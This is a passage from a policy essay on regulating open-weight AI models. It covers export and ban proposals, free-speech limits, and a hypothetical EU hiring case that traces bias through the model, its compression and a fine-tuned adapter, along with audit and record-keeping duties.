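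An earlier American rule avoided the problem by exempting published weights. The rule, which the Commerce Department announced in January 2025, required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Some people want to go further and ban certain open-weight models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A government could order download sites to remove a model, forbid companies to use it, or refuse to buy products that contain it. Any of these measures would probably work on a hospital or a large employer, but they would not delete the copy on a scammer's laptop. A ban on downloads would also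 make it harder for independent auditors to get the model.

The First Amendment might also limit a licensing scheme in the United States. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, partly because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning applies less well to weights, because hardly anyone can read them.

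### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company in an EU country gives its recruiters a screening tool that runs on their office laptops and uses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. A volunteer compressed the model to 4 bits and posted it on a download site, and a contractor trained an adapter for it on the company's past hiring decisions. The tool scores each application, and the recruiters interview people who score above 60. In January 2027 the company rejects a woman with good qualifications, and she suspects that the tool marks women down.

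The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the applicant has to rely on older laws. Under EU data protection law she can ask for a copy of her personal data, including her score if the company saved it. If the company decided by automated means alone, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied in terms the person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. A copy of the model's weights would presumably not be enough either. But if a recruiter seriously reviewed her job application, the company can argue that the decision was not automated and that it owes her only the data.

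EU equality law also helps her. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. The data protection authority has stronger powers. It can order the company to provide information and can inspect its premises and equipment, including the laptops.

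| Party | What it could be made to produce | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Model files, instructions, cut-off score, saved scores, hiring records, any risk assessment | Scores or answers that nobody logged |
| Recruiters | Testimony about how they used the scores | An accurate memory of one application |
| Contractor | Fine-tuning examples, contract, test results | Tests that it never ran |
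| Volunteer | In practice, perhaps nothing | A real name and address |
| Download site | Upload record and the file's hash | Any knowledge of how people used the file |
| Laptop maker | Technical specifications | Any part in the decision |
| Developer | Copyright policy and summary of training content | The training data itself |

If the files survive, an auditor can run each stage of the model separately, which would be very hard with a hosted tool. In an invented example, the auditor takes 1,000 applications, writes a male and a female version of each, and counts how many of each version score above 60.

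| Version of the model | Male versions that pass | Female versions that pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Compressed | 40% | 37% | 3 points |
| Compressed, with adapter | 41% | 24% | 17 points |

The adapter accounts for 14 of the 17 points. Its training examples were the company's own hiring decisions, so that part of the gap traces back to the employer, and both the employer and the contractor can be asked for the records. If the gap had been much smaller, the auditor would have needed other tests before clearing the tool, because swapping names and pronouns can miss bias.

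Suppose the original model had shown the 17-point gap by itself. The auditor could still prove the gap, but finding its cause would require the training data, and the developer has to publish only a summary of that. The developer may also be in another country, and the AI Act doesn't require the developer of an exempt open model to appoint a representative in the EU, so the auditor could not trace the cause any further. The employer would still have to answer for the gap, because an employer generally cannot escape equality law by blaming a supplier's software. The applicant might therefore win her case without anyone learning why the model did what it did.

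An investigation can also end much earlier. If the recruiters' program saved prompts but no answers, or the company replaced the laptops in the spring, it may be impossible to show what score she received. An auditor could recalculate the score from the application and the right files, but only if somebody had recorded which files those were.

If she were rejected in January 2028, she could find out more about the decision, unless the tool was old enough to be exempt from the new rules. The company would have to tell applicants about the system, and she could ask for a clear explanation of its role in the decision. The company would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an applicant who waited seven might find that they had been lawfully deleted. Testing for bias would also be easier. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal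 data to detect bias. Without data on applicants' ethnicity, a company can't easily check how the tool treats different ethnic groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments also simplify the documentation that smaller companies must write.

In the United States, her rights would depend more on where she lived. Federal rules require most employers to keep job applications for a year, and longer once somebody files a charge. California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain hiring tools. The audit compares how often different groups pass:

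impact ratio = group's pass rate ÷ highest group's pass rate

If real applicants passed at the rates in the last row of the table, the ratio for women would be 24 ÷ 41, or 0.59. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritise cases that rest on unequal results alone, though applicants can still sue. They might also be able to sue the contractor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue the maker of hiring software as the employers' agent.

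### Light duties and the right to look

The case for light duties on open developers is reasonable but limited. A regulator that can download a model needs the developer's description less, and CAISI learned more from running DeepSeek V4 Pro than it could have from DeepSeek's technical report. Heavy paperwork would burden universities, volunteers and small companies most. Some would stop publishing weights, which would leave auditors with less to inspect. The developer of a general-purpose model also can't foresee every use, whereas an employer using it to choose staff knows its purpose and can test the model for it.

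The right to audit a public model does not ensure that anyone will. An audit takes time and money, and the model's other users benefit without contributing, so each user has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and CAISI has published assessments of only a handful, nearly all of them leading Chinese releases. A modified 8-billion-parameter model with a few hundred downloads will probably never be independently audited.

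Even a legal duty to audit may achieve little without enforcement. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers after New York City's law took effect. The students found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide whether their software falls within the rules. That discretion makes it very hard for an applicant or the city to tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

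Publishing a fault also doesn't oblige anyone to repair it. The volunteer who compressed the model has no obligation to the applicant, and the developer of an open model without systemic risk has no general duty under the AI Act to correct a bias that an auditor reports. The company using the model could be made to stop, but only for its own applicants. Another employer could keep using the same file until someone complained there too.

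Light documentation duties are therefore easiest to defend for facts that others can learn from the weights, such as how a model behaves in tests, and much harder for facts that only the developer has, especially what was in the training data. Stricter rules for developers would not have helped the rejected applicant learn which file scored her, though. For that, she needs the employer to test the finished tool and keep its logs, which European law will not clearly require until December 2027.
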